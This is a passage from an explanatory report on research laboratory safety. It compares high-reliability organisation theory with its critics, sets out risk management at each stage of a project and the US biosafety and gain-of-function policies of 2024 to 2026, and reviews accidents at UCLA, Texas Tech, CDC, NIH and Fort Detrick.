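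More checking does little against an error of this kind, because each checker confirms only that a part meets its specification. Similarly, a second person at Cerro Grande could have checked the burn boss's addition perfectly and still reached the wrong total, because the scale was faulty. Leveson and colleagues regard redundancy as one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, or install an interlock, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens an access door.

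In Leveson's own approach, safety is a problem of control. Analysts identify the limits a system must stay within and who or what enforces each one, from the machinery up to the regulator. They then look for places where a person or computer might act on a mistaken picture of what is happening.

The paper criticises Perrow just as strongly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner of his chart, though both have had few accidents of the kind he feared. He put manufacturing in the safest corner, but refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it failed, which would make his argument circular.

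The Berkeley cases don't refute Perrow either, because they may not be tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can usually delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere.

Stop-work authority also depends on this slack, because giving frontline staff the power to stop is safest where stopping leaves the system in a safe state. The junior sailor who waves off a landing needs to know little about the rest of the ship, because the aircraft returns to open sky. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

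### Who gets the blame?

Silbey's main concern is how managers use the idea of safety culture. She counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade. She argues that talk of safety culture spread as regulators, unions, insurers and the courts put less pressure on companies to prevent accidents, though she does not claim that one trend caused the other. She thinks this talk tends to shift responsibility to individuals, often those with the least power.

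After the Bhopal leak, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors cited hundreds of longstanding violations there.

An accident at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel blamed the fatigue on managers, who had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff. BP had also drawn confidence from its falling rate of individual injuries, which covers slips and falls but is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

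The same panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times and held BP's board responsible for that culture. People can therefore use the idea to place blame higher in an organisation, and the IAEA's definition expressly includes what managers must provide. Silbey's criticism is valid against a common misuse of the term.

It also exposes a gap in HRO theory, which barely addresses conflicts of interest. Deference to expertise takes more than a leader's decision to practise it. Silbey notes that junior staff often hold the critical information but cannot persuade their superiors to believe it. Staff who depend on a superior for their job may not try to persuade them.

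### What survives

The Berkeley fieldwork still gives a credible account of how some crews control dangerous work they understand well. Some of their practices, such as independent checks and protection for people who report mistakes, make sense without the theory. The evidence does not support the popular belief that an organisation becomes safe by adopting five principles. It does not support Perrow's strongest claim either, because accidents depend on the design of the particular system, which engineers can often simplify or give more slack.

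### How research differs from operations

Leveson and colleagues argue that the classic HROs had unusual advantages. They quote La Porte and Consolini's observation that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Researchers are less likely to have this advantage, because they run experiments to find out what they don't yet know.

| | Classic HROs | Research groups |
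|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nearly complete for the main task | Incomplete, because the aim is to learn something new |
| Technology | Changes slowly: carriers adopted only a few major changes in about 75 years | Methods and materials can change within one project |
| Staff | Stable in utilities and control rooms, but not on carriers | Many students and people on short contracts |
| Authority | Superiors can overrule anyone | Principal investigators have wide autonomy |
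| Rewards | Safe, steady service | Papers, grants and priority, the credit for being first |

The difference in staffing matters less than it seems to, because many doctoral students stay longer than the carrier crews that Rochlin and colleagues studied. But a sailor's replacement learned much the same job, while a student may inherit a procedure from someone who has already left and then change it for a new experiment.

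Surprise is a more serious difficulty. Experienced sailors could spot departures from routine because they knew the routine, but in a new experiment nobody yet knows what is normal. An unexpected result may be a discovery, a mistake or an early sign of danger, and the researcher has a professional reason to hope it is a discovery.

HROs also avoid learning their main task by trial and error, but researchers cannot avoid it. They can, however, separate errors about the research question from errors about the hazard. For example, a chemist may try fifty reactions that fail to make the desired compound, all in quantities too small to hurt anyone.

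Authority poses a different problem, because deferring to expertise does not help much when the expert is the person taking the risk. On a carrier, an officer who ignores safety rules has a superior who can remove him. In a research group, the principal investigator often knows the experiment best, decides how it proceeds and gains most from finishing it quickly. A student who wants to stop the work may depend on the same person for a degree and a reference.

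Leveson and colleagues name the pursuit of scientific knowledge as a mission that competes with safety. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave its shuttle staff a computer screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the International Space Station. Researchers racing a rival group already feel similar time pressure, but hurrying may gain them less than they expect. When Leveson's team modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because it created more rework, and it made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both schedule and budget. These results come from a simulation of one engineering programme, so they are only suggestive for a small laboratory.

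Most university departments also lack the outside pressure to avoid failure that HROs face. Bourrier thinks people forget about this pressure when they borrow the HRO label. However, governments and the public have sometimes halted whole lines of biological research.

### The case for transfer

Tim Trevan (2015), an adviser on biosafety and biosecurity, argued in *Biological research*, published in *Nature*, that biologists should learn a safety culture from the nuclear industry and other HROs. The US Department of Defense had recently suspended work at nine biodefence laboratories because inspectors found live anthrax outside a containment area. In his view, these laboratories had plenty of rules, training and equipment but lacked a safety culture.

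He did not want them to copy everything. A nuclear plant can account for its material by measuring what enters and leaves, but a tiny biological sample may be enough to grow a dangerous quantity. Guards and gates are affordable at a few hundred power stations, but not at the far larger number of laboratories and hospitals that handle hazardous organisms. Biology also relies on open collaboration.

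In his view, the habit of asking what could go wrong should transfer. He thought most laboratories were in "compliance mode", in which staff follow outside rules and leave safety to a biosafety officer. At an animal-disease laboratory in Afghanistan, staff exactly followed a Western procedure for bagging infectious waste, but the bags piled up because the laboratory had no budget for the fuel to burn them.

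Trevan recognised that managers can rarely dismiss tenured professors or withhold their bonuses, and that most basic-research laboratories reward papers ahead of safety. He suggested relying on colleagues instead. In a 2010 study of 1,600 safety professionals, peers' expectations appeared to influence behaviour at work even more than management's did. Trevan proposed that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention try the HRO approach in one of its own laboratories before extending it.

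His diagnosis of compliance mode is persuasive, but his evidence that the remedy works comes from outside research organisations. He cites Alcoa, a metals manufacturer that cut lost workdays from 1.86 to 0.18 per 100 work years over a decade. This is an impressive fall, but BP's experience shows why fewer ordinary injuries need not mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

Trevan also thought the HRO approach would be especially valuable in new fields such as gene editing, where researchers have no standard procedures. Leveson and colleagues would expect the reverse, since researchers observed HRO practices in places where people knew their technology thoroughly. Both can be partly right. Anyone can ask how an experiment might go wrong or how others might misuse it, and revise the plan as results arrive, but people in a new field lack the decades of experience that let a carrier crew answer such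 questions well.

### Making the hazardous routines reliable

Much of the work around an experiment is routine, such as sterilising samples, moving gas cylinders, disposing of waste and checking who may enter a room. Some of these tasks closely resemble operations on an aircraft carrier, even when the research itself does not. In the anthrax incidents that worried Trevan, staff had failed to sterilise samples properly, a step that did not depend on what the scientists hoped to discover. He called handling dangerous pathogens in a controlled environment one of the easier biological risks to contain.

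This suggests that HRO methods transfer only partly to laboratories. They fit a laboratory task best when people understand the hazard well, repeat the task often and can pause without creating a new danger. A technician who doubts that a sample is sterile can leave it sealed for another day with little harm, so a laboratory can give everyone the right to hold a shipment. Halting a chemical reaction midway may be more dangerous than letting it finish, so the group needs to work out a safe way to stop before starting the reaction.

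The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows what such a limit can achieve. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine's hull and the systems that help it recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that the Navy had lost no submarine through a failure of hull integrity in the programme's 45 years, though it had lost submarines in other ways. They add that safety rarely conflicts with the mission in this case, because a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission. A laboratory could similarly treat a few rules as absolute, such as never sending out a sample without proof that it is sterile, and leave researchers free to argue about the rest.

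Reliable routines cannot control a hazard that nobody has recognised, or one that lies in the result itself, such as a method for making a virus more transmissible. Researchers have to address those hazards by choosing safer materials, working on a smaller scale or deciding not to do the experiment. They also have to notice when a familiar task has become an experiment again. A treatment that kills one strain of bacteria may not kill another, and a technician will not discover this by following the old procedure perfectly.

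## How is risk managed at each stage of a research project?

Managing risk across a research project means asking each question about risk as early as anyone can answer it, then asking it again when better information arrives. A principal investigator who is planning an experiment can easily replace a dangerous material with a safer one, but can only guess at what might go wrong. Two years later, the investigator knows far more about the risk but can change much less, because the material is already in the freezer, a student's thesis depends on it, and people have heard the result at a conference.

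| Stage | What people can know | Who is best placed to see the risk | What is still cheap to change | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and design | General hazards of the materials and method | The research group and its colleagues | Almost everything | Comparing alternative designs |
| Funding | The plan on paper, beside rival plans | The funder's staff and outside reviewers | Aims, scale and the safety budget | Funder review |
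| Approval | The rooms, equipment, training and procedures | Safety staff and a local committee | Containment and the order of the work | Institutional committee |
| Conduct | What happens in practice | The people at the bench | The next step | Hazard analysis and staged scale-up |
| Publication or release | The result, and who might misuse it | Co-authors, editors and security experts | Detail, timing and access to materials | Pre-publication review |
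| Follow-up | What went wrong, and what others did with the result | The laboratory, its funder and health authorities | The next project | Incident review |

### From idea to approval

The design stage is the best time to remove a hazard. Researchers can ask whether a weakened strain, a smaller quantity or existing samples would answer their question. They may be attached to their original plan, so it helps if a colleague with no stake in the project spends an afternoon arguing for a safer version.

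A funder is often the first reader of a proposal who can reject it and does not need the project's results. It can also include money for safety in the grant, such as a technician's salary or a better safety cabinet. But funders mostly choose reviewers for their scientific judgment, and those reviewers see only what the applicants wrote.

The local committee knows the building and the people, so it is well placed to judge whether a room is suitable for a virus. In the United States, institutions that do genetic engineering with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, must have an Institutional Biosafety Committee. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, they must also post the minutes of every committee meeting held since June 2025 on a public website. By the time a committee reviews a project, the investigator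 may have won the grant and hired staff, so the committee will find it easier to add conditions than to refuse approval or reopen the question of whether the experiment is needed.

### The Integrated Safety Management loop

All these checks come before the work begins. The US Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and many others that do open science, uses a method that continues through the work itself. In 1995 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, urged the department to plan safety as part of each job instead of running it as a separate programme. The department adopted Integrated Safety Management the following year. It has five steps:

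1. **Define the work.** The team writes down what it will do, with what, where and in what quantity.
2. **Analyse the hazards.** People who know the task and people who know the hazards work out what could go wrong.
3. **Develop controls.** The usual order of preference is to remove the hazard, then to contain it with equipment, then to rely on procedures, and only then on gloves and goggles.
4. **Work within the controls.** Somebody confirms that the controls are in place before the work starts, and the team stays inside them.
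5. **Feed back.** The team records what differed from the plan and uses it to define the next job.

Much depends on the first step, describing the work in enough detail for a colleague to analyse the risks. If the description is "Heat 50 millilitres of this mixture to 60 degrees for three hours in fume hood 4" rather than "Make some of compound A", the colleague can ask whether the vapour can catch fire and who will be in the room during the second hour.

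The same loop works at several scales. A laboratory director can run it once a year for a whole building, and a technician can run it in ten minutes before moving a gas cylinder.

Integrated Safety Management makes the managers who direct the work responsible for its safety, so that they don't treat safety as someone else's job. The safety office advises them. In a university group, though, that manager is the principal investigator, so a university that adopts the system also needs someone outside the group who can refuse to let the work begin.

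### When the experiment changes

Research escapes review most easily when it changes partway through, because the formal approvals came earlier and applied to a plan. Under Integrated Safety Management, a change to the defined work sends the team back to the first step. A laboratory can decide in advance which changes count:

- a new material, organism or strain
- a larger quantity, or a higher temperature or pressure
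- a different room or piece of equipment
- a new person doing the work, or the departure of the one who knew it best
- a result that nobody predicted
- news from outside, such as an accident in another laboratory that used the same method

Quantity is on the list because a reaction that is safe on a small scale may not be safe on a larger one. If a chemist makes ten times as much of a compound in a larger flask of the same shape, the mixture gives off ten times the heat, but the flask has only about 4.6 times the surface area (10^(2/3)). Each millilitre then has less than half as much surface through which to lose heat, so a reaction that stayed cool in the small flask may run out of control in the large one. In a staged scale-up, the chemist increases the quantity in small steps and measures the temperature at each step before going on.

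Small steps are also risky if people compare each run only with the one before. Ten successive increases of 20% each look modest, but together they multiply the quantity about sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). People can detect this drift with a fixed limit, measured from the plan the committee approved, without relying on anyone to judge when it has gone too far.

How narrowly to define the approved work is a matter of judgment. If the description is as broad as "studies of respiratory viruses", almost no change will trigger a new review. But if it specifies every volume to the millilitre, researchers will have to stop for review several times a day and will soon fill in the forms without thinking. A sensible compromise is to approve a range and set its limits where the kind of hazard changes, such as the volume above which a spill would no longer fit in the tray.

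Unexpected results are harder to handle because a group cannot set numerical limits for them. It can still write down, before work starts, which findings would make it stop and call someone. This helps the most junior person, who is often the first to see such a finding and the least confident about interrupting.

### Publication and follow-up

Before publication, reviewers can judge the result itself for the first time. They can ask authors to leave out a method, delay the paper or share materials only with approved laboratories. Each option limits other scientists' ability to repeat the work and check it. Pre-publication review also comes late. The group may already have described its findings in a talk, thesis or preprint, and an editor has no control over the samples stored in its laboratory.

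Follow-up includes tracing samples, disposing of leftovers and examining what went wrong. Under the current rules on NIH's page, institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations in genetic engineering research within 30 days. They must report some accidents immediately, depending on the laboratory's biosafety level (1 to 4). Immediate reporting is required for spills that clearly expose someone in a level 2 laboratory, and for any possible exposure at levels 3 and 4.

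NIH may soon change these rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending oversight from genetic engineering to all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, including unmodified pathogens that infect people. Institutions would have to report any incident at levels 3 and 4, along with every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026). They would therefore report more near misses from the laboratories where an accident could do the most harm. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH has not yet issued a final policy.

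### Who is responsible for which stage?

There is little systematic evidence on how institutions carry out these reviews. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, reports in its *Visibility Initiative for Responsible Science (VIRS)* that the organisations that fund, support and oversee life science have no established best practices for preventing accidents or misuse, and share what they know informally. VIRS grew out of a 2019 workshop of funders, publishers and researchers, and NTI says its main product drew on consultations and interviews with over 70 experts.

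For *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (2023), Greene, Brink and colleagues began with a list of 380 organisations. They found some evidence of a practice for managing biological risk at 52 of them, about one in seven. They approached 33, heard back from 22, completed nine case studies and published eight. They also interviewed people at 12 further organisations without attributing particular practices to any of them.

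The eight come from different parts of the research cycle. Two are publishers, the journal *Science* and the American Society for Microbiology's journals, and two are national biosecurity offices, in Denmark and the Netherlands. The others are a university biosafety office, a student competition in genetic engineering, and two facilities that build or analyse DNA for other researchers.

These numbers are the closest thing to a survey of the field, but they should be interpreted cautiously. The other six in seven may well have had practices that left no public trace. The eight volunteered, so they are probably better organised than most. The Casebook is good evidence of what careful organisations do and what they find difficult, but it cannot show how common their practices are or how many accidents those practices prevent.

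Greene and colleagues found it unclear who should manage which risks, both within and between organisations, as a project moves from proposal to publication. A risk could be missed if a funder assumes that the university's committee will examine the danger, while the committee assumes that the funder has already judged the experiment worth doing. An editor who receives the finished paper may then assume that both did their jobs. Greene and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning these responsibilities and giving organisations money or other support to carry them out.

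They also found that many organisations screen projects against lists of worrying organisms or experiments. A list is quick to use but can miss a project that fits none of its categories. Asking what harm a result could do catches more of these projects, but takes more time and expertise, which some organisations struggled to find.

Organisations rarely share their practices, partly because they rarely write them down. A biosafety officer who has handled difficult cases for twenty years may have no document to send to a colleague elsewhere. Greene and colleagues also found that organisations valued learning from others but were reluctant to share, especially in public. Some of the information is sensitive. Details of a screening system could help someone get around it, and disclosing its failures could embarrass the institution.

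One proposal is for researchers to share experience privately within trusted networks and to use a standard format for recording how each project handled its risks. Members may be more candid in private, but a small laboratory outside the network learns nothing from what they share. Civil aviation's national reporting systems have a wider reach, and biology has no equivalent.

### US rules on high-risk biological research

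Since 2024, the United States has twice changed its rules on dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm, and on experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

A 2024 federal policy combined earlier rules and sorted the research it covered into two categories. The first was research on listed agents and toxins that might produce certain harmful outcomes. The second was research likely to make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous. Under NIH guidance, a researcher who thought a project might qualify had to work with an institutional review body to decide which category, if either, applied.

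The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, 40 projects stopped in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

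The replacement took more than fourteen months. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy also bars federal funding for life science research in "countries of concern".

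Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that this approach replaces a limited list of pathogens with a judgment about consequences. It closes the gap that Greene and colleagues saw in lists, and it requires much more of the people making the judgment.

Those people have duties at nearly every stage of the research cycle:

- **Before applying**, the principal investigator must decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, or might become so, and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application.
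- **If the answer is "might"**, the investigator and a review entity of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the funder, normally within 90 days.
- **During the work**, the investigator must keep reassessing it. If it may have become prohibited research, the investigator must halt immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.
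- **At publication**, the policy is much weaker. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure.

The rules were not fully in operation by late 2026. One passage of the policy gave funders 120 days to issue guidance and another gave them 180, so the deadline was either November 2026 or January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until NIH had its own requirements in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes with entries up to mid-November, still described the research as paused and included no such requirements.

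Officials and scientists disagree about whether the new standard is clearer. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by a federal health preparedness agency, presents it as a "single, clear standard" replacing several subjective ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters in an account carried by Huxiu that it could be too lax or too strict in practice. The text supports his worry, because it says an experiment has "potential" to cause a listed outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but gives no number. One committee could set the threshold at 1% and another at 10%, and both could claim to be following the policy.

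The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself, warning that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in facilities and training so researchers can do the work safely. Defenders of the ban can answer that better facilities would not make a dangerous result safe to publish.

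The penalties may also discourage late reporting. An investigator who fails "to recognize and report" prohibited research can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. This is a strong reason to look carefully at the start, but a researcher who realises in the second year that the warning signs were there in the first may fear that reporting them will look like a confession. Aircraft carriers got sailors to report lost tools by commending them for it. Funders could reduce this fear by promising in their guidance to treat honest, late recognition differently from concealment.

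The policy also leaves gaps. An institution that takes federal life science money must check all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, but a wholly private laboratory is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. Purely computational work, such as designing an organism in software, is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, though the policy applies once somebody proposes to make the organism.

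DNA suppliers add another check while the work is under way. By 13 July 2027, researchers with NIH funding must order synthetic DNA only from companies that follow federal screening rules. A supplier sees what a laboratory is buying, which may differ from what the laboratory told a committee. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that this requirement also covers only federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it.

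### One project from start to finish

Suppose a university group wants to find out why a vaccine for a livestock disease works poorly in some herds. This hypothetical project runs under the July 2026 policy as if every part were in force. One of its four experiments could, as a side effect, produce a form of the pathogen against which the vaccine is less effective, which is one of the seven listed outcomes. The investigator thinks of the project as vaccine research and does not notice this.

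The problem is easiest to catch at the design stage. A veterinarian from another department might ask whether samples already collected from farms would answer the research question, but nobody outside the group attends the planning meeting.

The investigator then attests that the project has no potential to become dangerous gain-of-function research. This answer is based on what the group intends, although the definition also covers unintended outcomes. Because the answer is "no", the group does not have to analyse the risks and benefits. The university's official certifies the form. The funder's staff could still spot the error when they read the proposal, and the national review body may audit up to 25% of "no" answers each year. If it audits 25% at random and recognises half the mistakes it examines, it has a one in eight chance of catching this one.

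Next, the biosafety committee inspects the room and approves it for the original pathogen. One member could ask what the most dangerous material in the freezer might be when the project ends. Dropping or redesigning the fourth experiment at this stage would still delay the project by only a few weeks.

The form has now passed the investigator, the official, the funder and the committee. These four checks were not independent, because the last three relied on the investigator's description, which left out the risk. If they had been independent, and each had an even chance of catching the problem, it would have got past all four only one time in 16.

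Seven months later, a doctoral student finds that one batch of samples seems to respond less to the vaccine. It could be a labelling mistake, and she has a committee meeting in three weeks. But if the group has listed this finding among those that stop the work, she knows to report it that day. The investigator halts the experiment, locks the samples away and notifies the university and the funder within 24 hours. Somebody must also have planned in advance how to stop, since live samples need secure storage and any animals still need care. The review entity can then decide whether the group should destroy the batch, and the loop starts again as the group redefines the work.

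If a researcher doesn't report a hazardous result, a co-author or editor may still recognise the hazard when reading the manuscript. They can withhold details from publication, but by then the university has to find every sample, including any the group has mailed to collaborators.

Whoever catches the problem, the follow-up review should ask why the investigator answered "no" on the form. In this case, the investigator answered a question about possible results as if it were about aims, and other groups at the university have probably done the same. Rewording the question will help future applicants, but someone also has to reread the answers on the old forms for projects already under way.

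## What have serious laboratory accidents shown?

People who study accidents distinguish active failures from latent ones. An active failure is a mistake by the person doing the work, such as adding the wrong chemical. A latent failure is an earlier decision, usually made higher in the organisation, that can go years without causing harm before it contributes to an accident. The National Research Council notes that permanently fixing a safety problem at the bench often means finding the latent failures behind it. In the best-documented laboratory accidents, the latent failures had existed for months or years before the active failure, which took seconds.

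### The UCLA fire, December 2008

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out of the barrel. The liquid ignited and set her clothes on fire. She was not wearing a laboratory coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

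Sangji had been in the job for less than three months and was using more of the chemical than she had the first time she worked with it. The supplier advised chemists in writing to transfer large volumes through a tube under gas pressure instead of with a syringe. UCLA's safety inspectors had visited the laboratory two months earlier and recorded more than a dozen deficiencies, including people working without laboratory coats. They asked for corrections by 5 December, but the laboratory had not made them when the fire broke out.

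After that inspection, the principal investigator, Patrick Harran, could have insisted on lab coats, and the university could have stopped the work when the deadline passed. Harran described Sangji as an experienced chemist who had done the experiment before, and he may have believed that this was enough. But California's workplace safety regulator cited UCLA for failing to document her training, for the missing protective clothing and for the uncorrected deficiencies, and fined it $31,875.

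In 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with felonies. The board settled in 2012 by agreeing to a safety programme for chemistry laboratories across the University of California and a $500,000 scholarship. Harran's 2014 agreement required him to do 800 hours of community service and pay $10,000 to a burns centre. UCLA also founded a centre to study laboratory safety. The regulator had authority over the case because Sangji was an employee. American workplace safety law generally does not protect students who are not employees, even when they do the same work.

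### The Texas Tech explosion, January 2010

A year later, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured an eye when a compound he was breaking up in a mortar exploded. His group was making small amounts of explosives for a detection project funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2011, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published a case study of the explosion.

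The two principal investigators thought everybody knew not to make more than 100 milligrams at a time. They had never written this limit down, and some students did not know it was a firm rule. Two students made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, so that one batch would give them enough identical material for all their tests. The injured student had seen that tiny amounts did not explode when wet with solvent, and assumed a larger amount would behave the same way. He took off his goggles when he thought he was finished, then went back to stir the powder once more.

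The board found two earlier near misses in the same research groups, and the university had no system for recording such incidents and sharing the lessons. The Department of Homeland Security had set no specific safety requirements for the project. The university's safety staff could inspect laboratories but had no authority over the professors who ran them. Some of those professors thought inspections infringed their academic freedom. The federal laboratory standard dealt mainly with substances that harm health through exposure, so a laboratory could comply with it without assessing whether a compound might explode.

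Afterwards, Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice-president for research, who does have authority over research groups. The board asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories, and the society later published it. Scaling up in stages and setting a written limit would probably have prevented this accident. Both require few resources, so they were most likely missing because nobody was responsible for asking for them.

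### The National Research Council's diagnosis

The *Safe Science* committee examined academic chemistry after these two accidents. It thought that universities had focused on complying with regulations, which Trevan later called "compliance mode". It also pointed to the autonomy of principal investigators, their rewards for papers and grants, and student turnover. Researchers often saw safety staff as police rather than colleagues who could help design an experiment.

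The committee assigned its main recommendations to people at different levels:

- **University presidents** should treat safety as a core value in what they do and pay for, and should have a risk management plan for laboratories.
- **Provosts** should make a good safety culture one of the criteria for faculty promotion, tenure and pay.
- **Heads of research and department chairs** should decide which kinds of research the institution can afford to do safely.
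- **Principal investigators and researchers** should write a hazard analysis in the laboratory notebook before an experiment.
- **Scientific and university associations** should set up an anonymous national system for reporting accidents and near misses, without punishment for those who report.

Changing the promotion criteria would do the most to alter a principal investigator's incentives, but it is hard to do fairly. A promotion committee can count papers, but it can't easily tell whether a group with no reported accidents is careful, lucky or failing to report them. The National Research Council's committee also wanted students and technicians to take a larger part in safety decisions, and cited studies linking worker involvement to better safety outcomes in chemical plants, oil and gas extraction and health care. Doctoral students have less job security than staff in those workplaces,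 so the benefit may be smaller in a university.

### Anthrax, influenza and smallpox, 2014

Government laboratories have more rules and safety staff than universities, but they can fail in similar ways. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) summarises three such incidents from 2014.

In January, a sample of mild bird flu at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) became contaminated with a highly dangerous strain. CDC sent the sample to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in March. Nobody there was exposed, because the staff happened to use a biosafety level 3 laboratory for a virus normally handled at level 2. CDC's investigation found that the poultry laboratory reported the problem to the CDC influenza team in May, but that CDC's leaders did not learn of it until July.

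In June another CDC laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with a procedure that nobody had validated for anthrax, then moved the samples to a lower-containment laboratory. Some of the bacteria survived, and 75 staff were exposed, though none fell ill. CDC's investigators found that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the work, and that a harmless strain would have served the purpose. The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006.

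In July, staff clearing out a cold room on the NIH campus found a cardboard box from the 1950s that held six sealed vials of smallpox virus. Two still contained live virus. By international agreement, only CDC and one Russian institute may hold smallpox. The Food and Drug Administration was leasing the room from NIH, and for decades neither agency had noticed the vials.

The White House responded that August by asking every federal and federally funded laboratory to pause, review its procedures and search its stores. The search did not uncover the faulty sterilisation that led the Defense Department to suspend work at nine laboratories the following year. In one typology that the National Research Council describes, organisations that respond this way are "reactive", with the motto "we do a lot every time we have an accident".

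### What happened to the 33 recommendations

The White House also asked two expert committees for longer-term advice. They reported in December 2014 and October 2015 and made 33 recommendations. Haines and Gronvall searched regulations, agency websites and news reports and found that, by 2022, the government had addressed 16 of the recommendations, partly addressed 11 and not addressed 6.

| Recommendation | Position by 2022 |
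|---|---|
| Document safety drills | Written into regulation |
| Teach staff how to use an anonymous hotline | Written into regulation |
| Rank inspection findings by severity | Done in 2017 |
| Make inspections more consistent | Inspectors had new training, but a 2018 review still found it insufficient |
| Create a committee of outside experts to advise the regulator | Not created |
| Fund research on which safety practices work | No programme |
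| Set up a no-fault system for reporting incidents | No system |

Agencies mostly completed the tasks that only required changing a rule or an inspection procedure. They did not complete several tasks that would have helped laboratories learn but needed yearly funding and an organisation willing to run them. The funding required was not large; Haines and Gronvall cite an estimate of $10 million to start a research programme, which could have tested methods of killing anthrax before anyone relied on them.

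The score is a poor measure of how much safer laboratories became. The review counted a recommendation as addressed if somebody had enacted it, whether or not it worked. It also gave all 33 recommendations equal weight, so a training course for customs inspectors counted as much as a national reporting system.

### The halt at Fort Detrick, April 2025

The Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland, belongs to NIH's infectious disease institute. It is one of the few places in the world where researchers can study viruses such as Ebola at biosafety level 4, the highest. On 29 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services stopped all research there. An NIH spokesman quoted by Gizmodo said the reason was that "personnel issues involving contract staff" had "compromised the facility's safety culture".

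*HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) gives a more specific account from an anonymous department official. The official said that a researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment during a lovers' quarrel, and that the facility's director had not reported it promptly. The department put the director on leave. The official also mentioned a separate incident the previous November. According to Congresswoman Sarah Elfreth's *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation in Demanding Answers on Research Pause* (2025), the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later told a Senate committee that the FBI was investigating and that a contractor might have been exposed to Ebola.

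If the account is true, the damage was sabotage by an insider, which is as much a security problem as a safety one. Senator Van Hollen (2026) and two other Maryland lawmakers date the incident to 10 March, seven weeks before the halt. The department's spokesman said the department acted as soon as it found out. If both accounts are right, news of possible tampering with equipment that protects people from Ebola took about seven weeks to reach the department.

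This case is much weaker evidence than the others because no investigator has published findings. The most detailed account comes from one unnamed official, who also blamed the previous administration for the facility's poor safety culture. Officials used the term "safety culture" to explain an alleged crime by one person, but did not say which shared habits they meant or how they would know when they had corrected those habits. In 2019, by contrast, CDC itself found the biosafety lapses that stopped research at a different Fort Detrick laboratory, run by the army (Williams, *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*).

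The facility has since moved towards reopening. In their letter of March 2026, the lawmakers wrote as if the halt had ended, but asked when it ended, what the FBI had found and whether any safety procedure had changed. The institute had meanwhile transferred the facility from its clinical research division to the division that runs its own laboratories. Minutes from NIH (2026) show that in June the biosafety committee approved level 4 work with Ebola, Marburg, Lassa and dangerous bird flu viruses, subject to a further review under the 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research. The committee noted that the facility could not yet do animal experiments at level 3. The approval does not show that any experiment had started.

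### How common are laboratory accidents?

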